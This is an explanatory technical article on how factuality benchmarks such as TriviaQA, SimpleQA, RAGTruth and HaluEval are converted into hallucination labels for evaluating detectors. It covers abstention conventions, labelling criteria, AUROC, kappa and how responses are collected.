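# Turning factuality benchmarks into hallucination labels, and how to treat abstentions

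## How a benchmark becomes a set of hallucination labels

Large language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that no evidence supports. A hallucination detector scores how likely each response is to contain one. Much of the demand for detectors comes from fields such as medicine and law, where even minor errors can have serious consequences, as Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. A detector can flag doubtful passages while the model is still writing, cause the system to withhold an answer, or choose between candidate responses. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the last of these uses with their own detector on pairs of responses from two small models. Picking the response with fewer flagged passages gave a hallucination rate of 41.1%, compared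 with 52.4% for picking at random.

Some hallucination detectors compare several answers that the model gives to the same question, since invented details tend to vary between attempts. Others use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. A third group needs access to the model's internal activations. This group includes probes, which are small classifiers, often linear, that researchers train on those activations. Most probes need labelled responses to learn from. A method that only compares answers needs no training, but researchers still need labelled responses to measure how well it works. Each response's hallucination label is 1 if it is hallucinated and 0 if it is not.

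Researchers usually derive hallucination labels from an existing dataset, called the source benchmark, rather than collecting them from scratch. The source is often a factuality benchmark, which was built to measure how often a model gets its facts right. Much of the conversion is mechanical, but it also requires several decisions that the benchmark's makers never had to make.

### One question, from answer key to AUROC

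*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected about 95,000 question–answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One of its questions is "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?", and the reference answer, which the benchmark counts as right, is Jack Higgins. To turn this pair into a labelled example, a researcher first puts the question to a language model. Suppose its answer is Ken Follett.

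A grader then compares the response with the reference answer. The grader may be a person, a rule that counts shared words, or another language model prompted to grade, called an LLM judge. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses the last two. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, a response counts as correct if its word-overlap score exceeds 50 out of 100. For TriviaQA, an LLM judge answers yes or no to whether the response means the same as any expected answer. Any sensible grader would mark "Ken Follett" as wrong, so this response gets the label 1. The label would be 0 if the model had named Jack Higgins.

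The detector is first used at this point. It has access to the question, the response and sometimes the model's activations, but not the reference answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) found that all the detection studies it reviewed used reference answers to build the labels but not to compute the detector's score. The detector has to work without reference answers because none are available in real use.

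If the detector gives the Follett response a score of 0.8, that score means little until we compare it with the scores of other responses. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one. For example, if two hallucinated responses score 0.8 and 0.4, and two non-hallucinated ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the hallucinated response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so we can compute it without choosing a threshold for triggering a warning.

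Most of the pairs this measure compares are responses to different questions, so a detector can score well by recognising hard questions, even if it cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) therefore also reports within-question AUROC, which compares only responses to the same question. Calculating it requires several responses per question.

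So far the grader has had two verdicts to choose from. Models also give responses that are neither right nor wrong, and Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, provided for them in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Their grader, a version of ChatGPT with instructions, returns one of three grades. One of their examples concerns the Dutch player who scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the men's 2022 World Cup (the reference answer is Wout Weghorst):

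- A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. Adding the minutes of Weghorst's goals does no harm.
- It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way. A response that names Weghorst and adds, with a show of doubt, that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too falls under this grade.
- It is not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it, as when the model says that it does not know.

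A response such as "I don't know" is an abstention. The hallucination label has only two values, so whoever creates the labels must decide how to treat abstentions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors through one pipeline, uses a similar three-way grade. Its LLM judge receives the question, the acceptable answers and any known wrong answers, and returns "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". The benchmark then labels hallucinations 1 and correct responses 0, and drops abstentions from the test, which is one of three possible ways to handle them.

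### Four kinds of source benchmark

TriviaQA and SimpleQA provide questions with short reference answers but no model responses. Each research team has to generate its own, so the labels depend on the model as well as the questions. The question sets also differ in how many wrong answers they are likely to yield. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes TriviaQA as saturated, meaning that it is too easy for current models, and a model that rarely errs produces few hallucinations to detect. SimpleQA is skewed toward wrong answers because its question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. Reference answers can also be unreliable. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, for instance because a question is ambiguous or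 reputable websites contradict each other.

A second kind of source comes with both responses and human labels. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave six models 2,965 tasks in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model is given relevant documents and should base its answer on them. Annotators then marked every passage that the documents contradicted or did not support. Of the 17,790 responses, 43.1% contained at least one such passage. These hallucinations arose naturally during ordinary tasks, and the labels did not depend on matching a short answer. But the responses come from 2023 versions of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so studying a newer model requires generating new responses and paying for new annotation. Two of the six models are also closed, so outside researchers cannot obtain the activations behind their responses and can only apply a probe by passing the text through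 another model. The labels also record agreement with the supplied documents, which may themselves be wrong.

Some benchmarks avoid annotation by using answers that were deliberately written to be false. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, instructed ChatGPT to write plausible but factually wrong answers. One example in their instructions is a question about which highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the hallucinated one is U.S. Highway 70. ChatGPT wrote two false versions for each item and then picked the more convincing, which yielded 30,000 hallucinations across question answering, dialogue and summarisation. Each is labelled a hallucination because ChatGPT was told to make it false, which assumes that ChatGPT followed its instructions.

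This part of HaluEval doesn't show how models hallucinate when no one has asked them to. Niu and colleagues warn that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones. The pairs also contain no abstentions, because each consists of a right answer and a wrong one. HaluEval separately includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled, 19.5% of them as hallucinated. Li and colleagues selected the queries on which three ChatGPT responses differed most, expecting hallucinations to be more common there, so these responses are not a neutral sample either.

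LongFact provides only prompts, 2,280 of them, which call for long, detailed answers. It has neither responses nor reference answers. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a factuality benchmark whose evaluation depends on search, meaning that the grader has to find the evidence. Obeso and colleagues generated responses to these prompts, and to a much larger set of their own, and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation. It marked each item as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Here too, three verdicts were reduced to two labels. The last two both became 1, so undecided cases counted as hallucinated. When a person independently checked 50 of the items, their labels matched Claude's in 84% of cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that a fair number of such labels are open to dispute.

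### Kappa, precision, recall and base rate

Figures such as that 84% are hard to interpret, because two graders will agree on some responses by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which the graders agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two graders each mark 50 of 100 responses as hallucinated and agree on 80. Chance alone would produce agreement on 50, so kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. If each instead marks only 10 as hallucinated and they agree on 90, raw agreement is higher, but chance agreement rises to 82%, so kappa falls to 0.44. For comparison, two people who independently labelled 300 question–answer pairs for Valjakka and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.808.

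Precision and recall describe a detector at a fixed threshold for flagging responses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags. If a test set contains 300 hallucinated responses and the detector flags 250 responses, 200 of them correctly, precision is 80% and recall is 67%. Flagging every response gives perfect recall, but precision then equals the share of hallucinated responses in the set.

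On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, GPT-4-turbo with a detection prompt had a recall of 90.6% and a precision of 33.2%. On the part where models described a business from structured data, recall was 100% and precision 64.3%. Precision was about twice as high on the second task, but hallucinated responses are also more common there. They make up 68.6% of that task in the corpus as a whole, compared with 29.1% of the first, so neither precision is far from what flagging every response would achieve.

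The base rate is the share of responses labelled as hallucinated. It varies with the questions. Using the same three models, Valjakka and colleagues found a base rate of 30.3% on TriviaQA and 72.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. It also varies with the model, from 38.0% for Gemma-2-9B to 51.0% for Mistral-7B on identical questions, and with how the researcher treats abstentions.

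### Where the abstentions go

A model asked 1,000 questions might answer 500 correctly, answer 300 incorrectly and abstain on 200. With the same grader's verdicts, the base rate of hallucination depends on how the researcher treats the abstentions. If they count as hallucinated, 500 of the 1,000 responses get the label 1, and the base rate is 50%. If they are dropped, 300 of the remaining 800 responses get that label, and the base rate is 37.5%. If they count as not hallucinated, the base rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

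How much this matters in practice depends on how often a model abstains. Wei and colleagues published the shares of correct, incorrect and not-attempted responses for eight 2024 models. Claude 3 Haiku, near one extreme, left 75.3% of the SimpleQA questions unattempted, while GPT-4o, near the other, left 1.0%. If "not attempted" counts as abstention, these two models' shares convert as follows.

| Abstentions are | 1,000-question example | Claude 3 Haiku, SimpleQA | GPT-4o, SimpleQA |
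|---|---|---|---|
| labelled hallucinated | 50% | 94.9% | 61.8% |
| dropped | 37.5% | 79.4% | 61.4% |
| labelled not hallucinated | 30% | 19.6% | 60.8% |

The choice of convention barely changes the base rate for GPT-4o but moves it by 75 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-4o under the first two conventions and by far the lower one under the third. The choice also determines which pairs of responses enter the AUROC calculation, so a detector's measured performance can change even though its scores stay the same.

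## Choosing what the label "hallucination" means

The criterion is the rule for deciding whether a response counts as hallucinated. Papers often don't state it, and readers can't infer it from the finished labels, because every criterion produces labels of 0 and 1. A researcher who compares detectors across two labelled datasets may therefore be comparing measurements of different things.

### Reference faithfulness and factual correctness

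Valjakka and colleagues set out two criteria for questions with short reference answers. Under reference faithfulness, a response is hallucinated if it makes any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if it makes a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim that is false. In symbols, for a response *a* and a set of reference answers *R*:

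faith(*a*, *R*) = 1[ ∃*c* ∈ claims(*a*) : *R* ⊭ *c* ]

fact(*a*, *R*) = 1[ ∃*c* ∈ claims(*a*) : *R* ⊨ ¬*c* ∨ (verifiable(*c*) ∧ ¬true(*c*)) ]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The first statement is "there is a claim *c* in the response that the reference does not support". The second is "there is a claim that the reference contradicts, or that is verifiable and not true". A verifiable claim is a specific one, such as a date, a name or a number, and "true" means that an annotator judged the claim correct. Annotators checked the reference first, and used Wikipedia or a web search only when the reference was not enough to decide.

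Take the question "What is the capital of France?", with the reference answer "Paris". Four kinds of response show where the criteria agree:

- "Paris." The reference supports the only claim, so both criteria give 0.
- "Paris, founded in 1887." The reference does not support the date, and the date is also false. Both criteria give 1, because each applies to the whole response and a right answer does not cancel a false detail.
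- "Lyon." This contradicts the reference, so both criteria give 1.
- "Paris, which lies on the Seine." The addition is true, but a one-word reference cannot support it. Reference faithfulness gives 1 and factual correctness gives 0.

Of the four responses, the criteria disagree only on the correct answer with a true addition. Such responses are very common because chat models tend to add background to a short answer. When Valjakka and colleagues deleted these additions, an LLM judge applying reference faithfulness wrongly flagged fewer than half as many of the answers that a person had accepted.

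If the reference is correct, it cannot support a false claim, so any response labeled a hallucination under factual correctness is also labeled one under reference faithfulness. Switching from factual correctness to reference faithfulness can therefore only raise the base rate of hallucination labels, and the increase is largest for verbose models. A detector trained on the resulting labels could learn to flag detail rather than error.

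Researchers can adopt reference faithfulness unintentionally if their labelling rule measures how closely a response's wording matches the reference. Such a rule cannot identify true additions, so Valjakka and colleagues class the labelling rules of several well-known detection papers as reference faithfulness.

### Consistency with what the model was given

Both of these criteria compare the response with a standard that the model may never have seen. Bang and colleagues argue that a response should instead count as hallucinated if it is inconsistent with the information available to the model, either in its training data or in its prompt. They treat truth about the world as a separate property, which they call factuality.

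One of their examples is a model whose training data end in September 2023. Someone asks it in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it describes the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is wrong, because Paris had hosted the games by then, but it agrees with the training data and so is not a hallucination. The same model would be hallucinating if it described the novels on sale at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

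The main argument for this distinction is that the two problems need different remedies. A model that abstains when it is unsure will hallucinate less, but it will still lack information about the Olympics. Supplying it with recent documents would help fill that gap. Another argument is that judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas one can judge hallucination against the evidence that the model was supposed to use. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces this argument to work by Augenstein and colleagues.

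Outside researchers can rarely search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues assume that it includes Wikipedia. They generate their questions and reference answers from about 45,000 good-quality Wikipedia pages. For long answers, they deliberately keep web search out of the grading because the web may contain facts newer than the model. This is a sensible approximation, but it does not fully match their definition, under which a claim supported by any part of the training data is not a hallucination. A falsehood that the model picked up from some other website should therefore get the label 0, but a grader who checks it against Wikipedia will give it a 1. In practice, the labels are close to reference-based ones, with references chosen from material that the model has probably seen.

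Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but they don't all define the terms the same way. Bang and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a claim that cannot be verified from the supplied document. Two papers can therefore report rates of "extrinsic hallucination" that measure different things.

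### Contradicted facts and invented ones

Some criteria are narrower than factual correctness. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) separates two types of factual error. A factual contradiction gets a verifiable fact wrong, for instance by naming the wrong person or place. A factual fabrication introduces something with no basis in established knowledge, such as the Storyhouse bookshop.

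They treat each type as its own yes-or-no task. In the contradiction set, 344 of 1,621 items are labelled 1, as are 339 of 1,616 in the fabrication set. A 0 means only that the annotators did not mark that type of error, so the response may still contain another type. Using the contradiction set as a general hallucination dataset would therefore train a detector on errors labelled as clean.

A grader also needs different evidence for the two types. One reliable source that disagrees with a claim can establish a contradiction, but to establish a fabrication the grader has to search and find nothing, so the result depends on how thorough the search was. The factual-correctness formula does not resolve this, because failing to confirm a claim does not show that it is false. Bang and colleagues avoid the problem in one of their tests by asking about invented subjects. They recombine parts of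 real species and medicine names, or have language models make up shops and products, and then check in a database or by web search that nothing of that name exists. Any information the model gives about such a subject must be made up. In their test of short factual questions, they count unverifiable answers as hallucinated, reasoning that each question has a known answer.

It is less clear whether fabrications are easier to detect. Liu and colleagues had six models judge both types and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on hallucinated items and its accuracy on non-hallucinated items. In a dataset where GPT-4o had inserted the errors on purpose, all six scored 12 to 18 percentage points higher on fabrications. In a dataset of ChatGPT and Llama responses with human annotations, they showed no consistent gap. At least part of the gap in the first dataset therefore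 comes from how that dataset was made.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Wrong answers can also have different causes. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig et al., 2024) separates cases where the model lacks the right answer from cases where it has the answer but still gets the question wrong. The model should abstain or consult a source in the first case, but a different prompt may be enough in the second.

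Their labelling procedure has two steps. First, they ask the model each question six times with a neutral prompt, taking its most likely answer once and sampling five more with some randomness. They label the case as ignorance if none of the six answers contains the reference answer, count the model as knowing the answer if all six do, and leave out questions with mixed results.

In the second step, the researchers take only the questions that the model knows and ask them again with a changed prompt. A wrong answer now counts as an error despite knowledge. They use four versions of the prompt. The mildest tells the model to be factual and precise. Another contains typing errors and casts the model as Bob, a weaker student who only needs to pass a test. The harshest starts with several wrong answers to other questions.

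Across three models and two question sets, the models made this kind of error on between 4% and 24% of the questions whose answers they knew. Even the mildest prompt caused some of these errors. Gemma-2-9B, for example, correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but answered "pentagon" when instructed to be factual.

The researchers then added an instruction to answer factually even if the text contained problems. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, but never more than 3.2% of the cases of ignorance. The difference is large, but the design made some difference likely. The errors despite knowledge occurred when a changed prompt led the model to give a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly, so another change of prompt could plausibly restore the correct answer.

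Labels of this kind are specific to one model. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of models by dividing the number of questions classed as known for both by the number classed as known for at least one. The overlap was about 0.8 for TriviaQA and 0.6 for Natural Questions. For errors despite knowledge, it was only 0.1 to 0.36. A dataset labelled for one model would therefore be a poor guide to another model's errors.

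*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) makes a related distinction by looking inside the model. The paper turns facts from Wikidata, a public database, into sentences for the model to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The answer "Chicago" is wrong but reflects a real pattern, because the two names often occur together in training text. The paper calls this an associated hallucination. If the model has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the hallucination is unassociated.

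To label a wrong completion, they block the model's attention to the subject's name, which keeps later words from drawing on it directly, and measure how far the model's probabilities for the next word shift. If the shift is larger than the average for correct answers, they call the hallucination associated. Otherwise they call it unassociated. For Llama-3-8B, this gave 3,506 correct completions, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

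Detectors separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers much better than they separated associated ones. Probes on Llama's activations reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations, but only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated ones. Two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject, scored 0.86 and 0.87 for unassociated hallucinations and did no better than chance for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true.

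The labelling method partly explains this pattern, because it labels hallucinations as associated when they depend on attention to the subject. But the same similarity to correct answers appeared when the researchers disrupted other parts of the computation, and the probe on the last word's activations also performed poorly. The finding seems credible for short factual completions by small models, though the researchers tested only two models and no long answers.

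The choice of questions affects which kind of hallucination a dataset contains. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's completions were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations made up almost three in ten errors. A source benchmark full of obscure facts will therefore yield mostly unassociated hallucinations, which probes detect easily. The same probe is likely to perform worse on familiar subjects, and labels based only on factual correctness would not show why.

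The two distinctions can classify the same error differently. If a model links Obama to Chicago but never produces "Honolulu", its error is an associated hallucination but counts as ignorance in the six-answer test. Simhi and colleagues also found somewhat more information in activations than the results on associated hallucinations might suggest. Their linear classifiers sorted responses into ignorance, error despite knowledge and correct answers with roughly 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

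### Five hard examples

The table applies four of the criteria to responses on which reasonable graders could disagree. In the last row, the reference is the supplied document.

| Response | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness | Consistency with training data and prompt | Fabrication only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | unclear |
| Outdated answer, updated reference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
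| Popular misconception | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lucky guess | 0 | 0 | depends on the training data | 0 |
| True claim missing from the supplied document | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

**A vague wrong answer.** Suppose a model answers HaluEval's question about the highway to Zilpo Road (U.S. Highway 60) with "one of the small local roads". Valjakka and colleagues tell their graders not to count a vague wrong answer as a hallucination unless it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail. This separates hallucination from general unhelpfulness, but it also lets a model lower its hallucination rate by being evasive. A strict grader might still decide that a small local road cannot be a U.S. highway, so the answer contradicts the reference. A model may also give a specific wrong answer but say that it is unsure. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that checking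 correctness alone treats this the same as a confident error.

**An outdated answer.** The table assumes that the reference is up to date. If the reference still lists Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, a newer model that correctly answers "Paris" contradicts it and gets a 1 under both formulas. Factual correctness does not prevent this, because its first condition applies whether or not the claim is true. An older model that answers "Tokyo" matches the reference, so an annotator who checks the reference first has no reason to look further. The safest course is to remove questions whose answers change, or to record when each reference answer was correct.

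TruthfulQA contains questions meant to elicit common false beliefs. Valjakka and colleagues labelled 30.6% of the responses to its questions as hallucinated under factual correctness. Bang and colleagues argue that TruthfulQA measures factuality and should not serve as a hallucination benchmark, because a model that repeats a misconception is often reproducing its training data accurately. They also found wrong reference answers in it. If a detector is meant to warn users, the source of a falsehood matters little, and the label should be 1. Including these cases could mislead research into how models make things up. A model may repeat a widespread belief every time someone asks, so a detector that looks for variation between answers would miss it.

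**A lucky guess.** If Brenda Johnston was in fact born in Portland, any criterion that considers only whether the answer is right would label the model's guess 0. A detector that correctly identified the model's lack of knowledge would then be penalized for flagging the guess. Cheang and colleagues define correct answers as knowledge that the model has reliably stored, but they label them by checking a single response, so these answers probably include some lucky guesses. Asking six times, as Simhi and colleagues do, would remove most of these, since a guess is unlikely to come out the same way each time. However, this requires several times as much generation and discards every question with mixed results. Lucky guesses matter most when there are few possible answers, as in yes-or-no questions.

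**A true claim missing from the supplied document.** A model summarising a news report might add a correct casualty figure from another source. This claim gets 0 under factual correctness and 1 under reference faithfulness. The stricter label, reference faithfulness, is easier to defend in this case.

### When faithfulness is the right target

People who ask for a summary, or for an answer based on particular documents, usually want to trace what they read back to those documents. Even a true addition from the model's memory defeats that purpose, because the reader cannot tell it from a false one. Chen and colleagues follow this reasoning in their dataset of answers based on supplied documents, where a sentence counts as unfaithful if the document does not mention its content. They also point out that faithfulness covers factual errors in such tasks if the document is accurate. Valjakka and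 colleagues agree that faithfulness is often the intended target in these tasks, and limit their criticism to questions asked without a source.

The criterion is more contentious when the document is wrong. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Olympics took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". The paper counts this true answer as a hallucination, which seems right because the user asked about the document's contents. But under the same rule, a medical summary that faithfully copies a wrong dosage does not count as a hallucination. A project that needs to catch both kinds of failure should record two labels, one for agreement with the document and one for truth.

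Factual correctness is the better default for short-answer benchmarks such as TriviaQA, because their reference answers were written to identify the right answer, not to list everything true that a model might add. The narrower criteria are most useful as a second label on responses already labeled for factual correctness.

| Criterion | What it assumes | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | The reference or document contains everything the response may say | Summarising; answering from supplied documents |
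| Factual correctness | Graders can establish whether specific claims are true, and the reference is right and current | Questions asked without a source; warnings to users |
| Consistency with training data and prompt | Researchers know, or can approximate, what the model was trained on | Studying how models invent content, apart from outdated or false training data |
| Contradiction or fabrication only | Graders can tell a wrong fact from an invented one, and a 0 does not mean error-free | Finding out which errors a detector misses |
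| Ignorance or error despite knowledge | Repeated answers show what a model knows | Choosing between a new prompt, an outside source and abstention |
| Associated or unassociated hallucination | The effect of blocking attention shows whether the model relied on a learned association | Testing what a probe has learned |

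## Collecting the responses to be labelled

How researchers collect responses affects how many are wrong and what kinds of errors they contain. It can also leave clues that let a detector predict the labels without detecting hallucinations, and careful grading will not remove them.

### Natural and injected hallucinations

The hallucinations in a dataset may be natural, as in RAGTruth, or injected, as in HaluEval. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a hallucination detector on three sets of answers based on supplied documents: the question-answering parts of HaluEval and RAGTruth, and their own dataset, TRIVIA+, which contains 3,224 natural answers from three models. They also ran an LLM judge that was not trained on the labels.

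| Dataset | Hallucinations | Base rate | Fine-tuned detector, F1 | Fine-tuned detector, AUROC | LLM judge, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | injected | 50% | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.815 |
| RAGTruth | natural | 29% | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.825 |
| TRIVIA+ | natural | 35% | 0.663 | 0.777 | 0.766 |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, tends to be higher when hallucinations are common. Flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.67 at a base rate of 50%, but only 0.52 at 35%. The base rate cannot explain the whole gap, because the datasets rank in the same order by AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate. Document length cannot explain the whole gap either. HaluEval's documents average 344 characters and those in TRIVIA+ about 9,300, but the fine-tuned detector's F1 was only 0.725 even on TRIVIA+ answers with documents under 1,000 characters.

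The LLM judge did no better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. The fine-tuned detector had an advantage over the judge because it was trained on many examples of how ChatGPT writes when asked for a falsehood. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers but not the right ones, so a detector can label them correctly by recognising ChatGPT's style. This is probably not the only reason the detector did better on HaluEval, because SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers and learns nothing from labels, also did better there, with an AUROC of about 0.91 compared with at most 0.80 on the other two datasets. ChatGPT's deliberate errors may also be more obvious.

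Injected labels can also be wrong in both directions. The model may fail to write a falsehood, and the supposedly clean answers may contain natural hallucinations that nobody checked for. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to plant errors in dialogue data, and had to correct so many failed attempts by hand that they later called the process inefficient.

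In two of their three tasks, CH-Wang and colleagues changed the source and not the response. For example, one response called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, while the altered source described him as one of the least well-known. The label of such a response cannot be inferred from its wording. Even so, they report that probes trained on injected errors transferred poorly to natural ones.

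The main argument for injecting errors is that natural ones can be scarce. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) argues that developers of a real application rarely have enough natural errors, even at an early stage, and that software developers routinely write artificial test cases. The paper accepts that natural hallucinations are more valuable. Injected errors seem reasonable for checking whether a detector catches a known type of mistake, but a detector's score on them is a poor estimate of how it will perform in use.

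Researchers can also increase the share of natural errors in a sample. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues put questions to a large commercial model and kept the questions where its answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer. They then put the same questions to two other models, and about 35% of the resulting answers were unfaithful to the documents. This selection may leave out errors that closely resemble the right answer, though detectors' AUROC varied by no more than 0.05 across levels of overlap in wording. Because of the selection, the 35% figure also doesn't measure how often these models hallucinate in general.

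### A model's own answers and other people's text

For a probe, it also matters who wrote the response. A language model's activations at each word depend on the prompt and the text so far. As CH-Wang and colleagues note, researchers can therefore reconstruct the activations later by passing the prompt and response back through the model. If the model generated the response, this should recover the original activations. The same procedure works on text by a person or another model, but the activations then come from processing text that the model might never have generated.

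The usual terms for these two cases are on-policy and off-policy. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), a paper on training vision-language models, points out that a model may give off-policy text a probability close to zero. Suppose a model knows that Jack Higgins wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, and a researcher feeds it the answer "Ken Follett". Its activations may reflect a mismatch between this name and the one it predicted, which may be absent when a model gives "Ken Follett" as its own answer. A probe trained on off-policy examples could learn to detect unexpected text, and would then miss the model's own errors.

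Direct evidence on this is limited. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, trained several detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions and tested them on answers from other models. One detector, a probe called SAPLMA, had an AUROC of 0.785 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers. It scored about the same on answers from three other Llama models, but only 0.638 on those from Qwen-2.5-14B. Another detector, TSV, scored higher on Llama-2-13B's answers (0.881) than on Llama-3.1-8B's (0.798).

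These results do not isolate the effect of authorship, because each model's answers form a different test set with its own mix of obvious and subtle errors. A cleaner experiment would train one probe on a model's own answers and another on text by others, then test both on the same natural answers. Without such evidence, a model's own responses are the safest data for training a probe to monitor it.

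### How the prompt and sampling settings change the mix

A prompt that permits "I don't know" turns some guesses into abstentions. Take the earlier example of a model that answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly, and abstains on 200. Suppose that without the option it guesses on those 200 questions and gets 20 right. It then gives 520 correct and 480 incorrect responses, so the base rate is 48%, compared with 37.5% when the option is given and abstentions are dropped. The errors also differ, because 180 of the 480 are guesses that the option would have prevented. The option may also lead a model to abstain on questions it could have answered correctly.

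The prompts in van Dijk (2026), *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, do not offer the option to abstain. For TriviaQA, the instruction is to answer briefly. For TruthfulQA, the model must choose from a list and reply with a single letter. A reply without a letter counts as incorrect, so this formatting rule would turn an abstention into an error even if nobody had decided to treat abstentions that way.

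Examples in the prompt can also change a detector's measured performance. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors on two models, with and without five example answers in the prompt. One detector was length-normalised entropy, which estimates uncertainty from the probabilities of several sampled answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, its average AUROC was 0.617 without the examples and 0.759 with them, although the same LLM judge graded both sets of responses. For Mistral-7B, it rose only from 0.633 to 0.659.

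Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely word. At higher temperatures, it will sometimes miss a question it usually gets right, and occasionally answer correctly when it is usually wrong. The wrong answers then include more chance errors, alongside errors the model would make every time.

CH-Wang and colleagues chose settings that would produce both kinds of label. Their model picked between the two most likely words at each step, and they adjusted the number of examples in the prompt until the balance looked reasonable. Across their three tasks, 28% to 70% of the natural responses contained a hallucination. These rates partly reflect the choice of settings, so they don't estimate how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use.

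Many detectors need varied answers to compare, but users usually see an answer produced with little randomness. *The Illusion of Progress* therefore grades one answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and gives the detectors ten others sampled at 1.0. This seems a sensible default because the labels then apply to the kind of answer a user would receive.

Longer answers are more likely to get the label 1, because one false claim is enough. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with one claim is hallucinated 5% of the time and an answer with ten claims 40%. *Hal-Eval* (2024) found a similar pattern when it varied the length of image descriptions from two vision-language models. Asking for brief answers therefore lowers the base rate, but it removes most of the partly wrong responses that a detector would meet in longer text.

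Length limits can introduce errors. Van Dijk stops answers after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and grades them by extracting the final number. If a correct solution runs past the limit, this method may extract an intermediate result and mark the answer wrong. Van Dijk also cuts HotpotQA's documents to 2,048 tokens, which could remove the passage the model needs. Researchers should count the responses that reach the output limit and regenerate them with a higher one.

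### Keeping a question's responses together

RAGTruth has six responses per task, so if a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the responses to training and 20% to testing, more than 99.9% of the test responses will share a task with at least one training response. A detector could then do well by remembering which tasks were hard or what the wrong answers looked like. All responses to the same task should therefore go into the same split, and so should all tasks about the same document.

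Chen and colleagues followed this rule and split off their validation data by document. Yang and colleagues split their data at random, which is less of a concern when each question has only one greedy answer. The validation data should also determine the threshold for flagging a response. Chen and colleagues instead used the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test set, and acknowledge that this may make their F1 scores optimistic.

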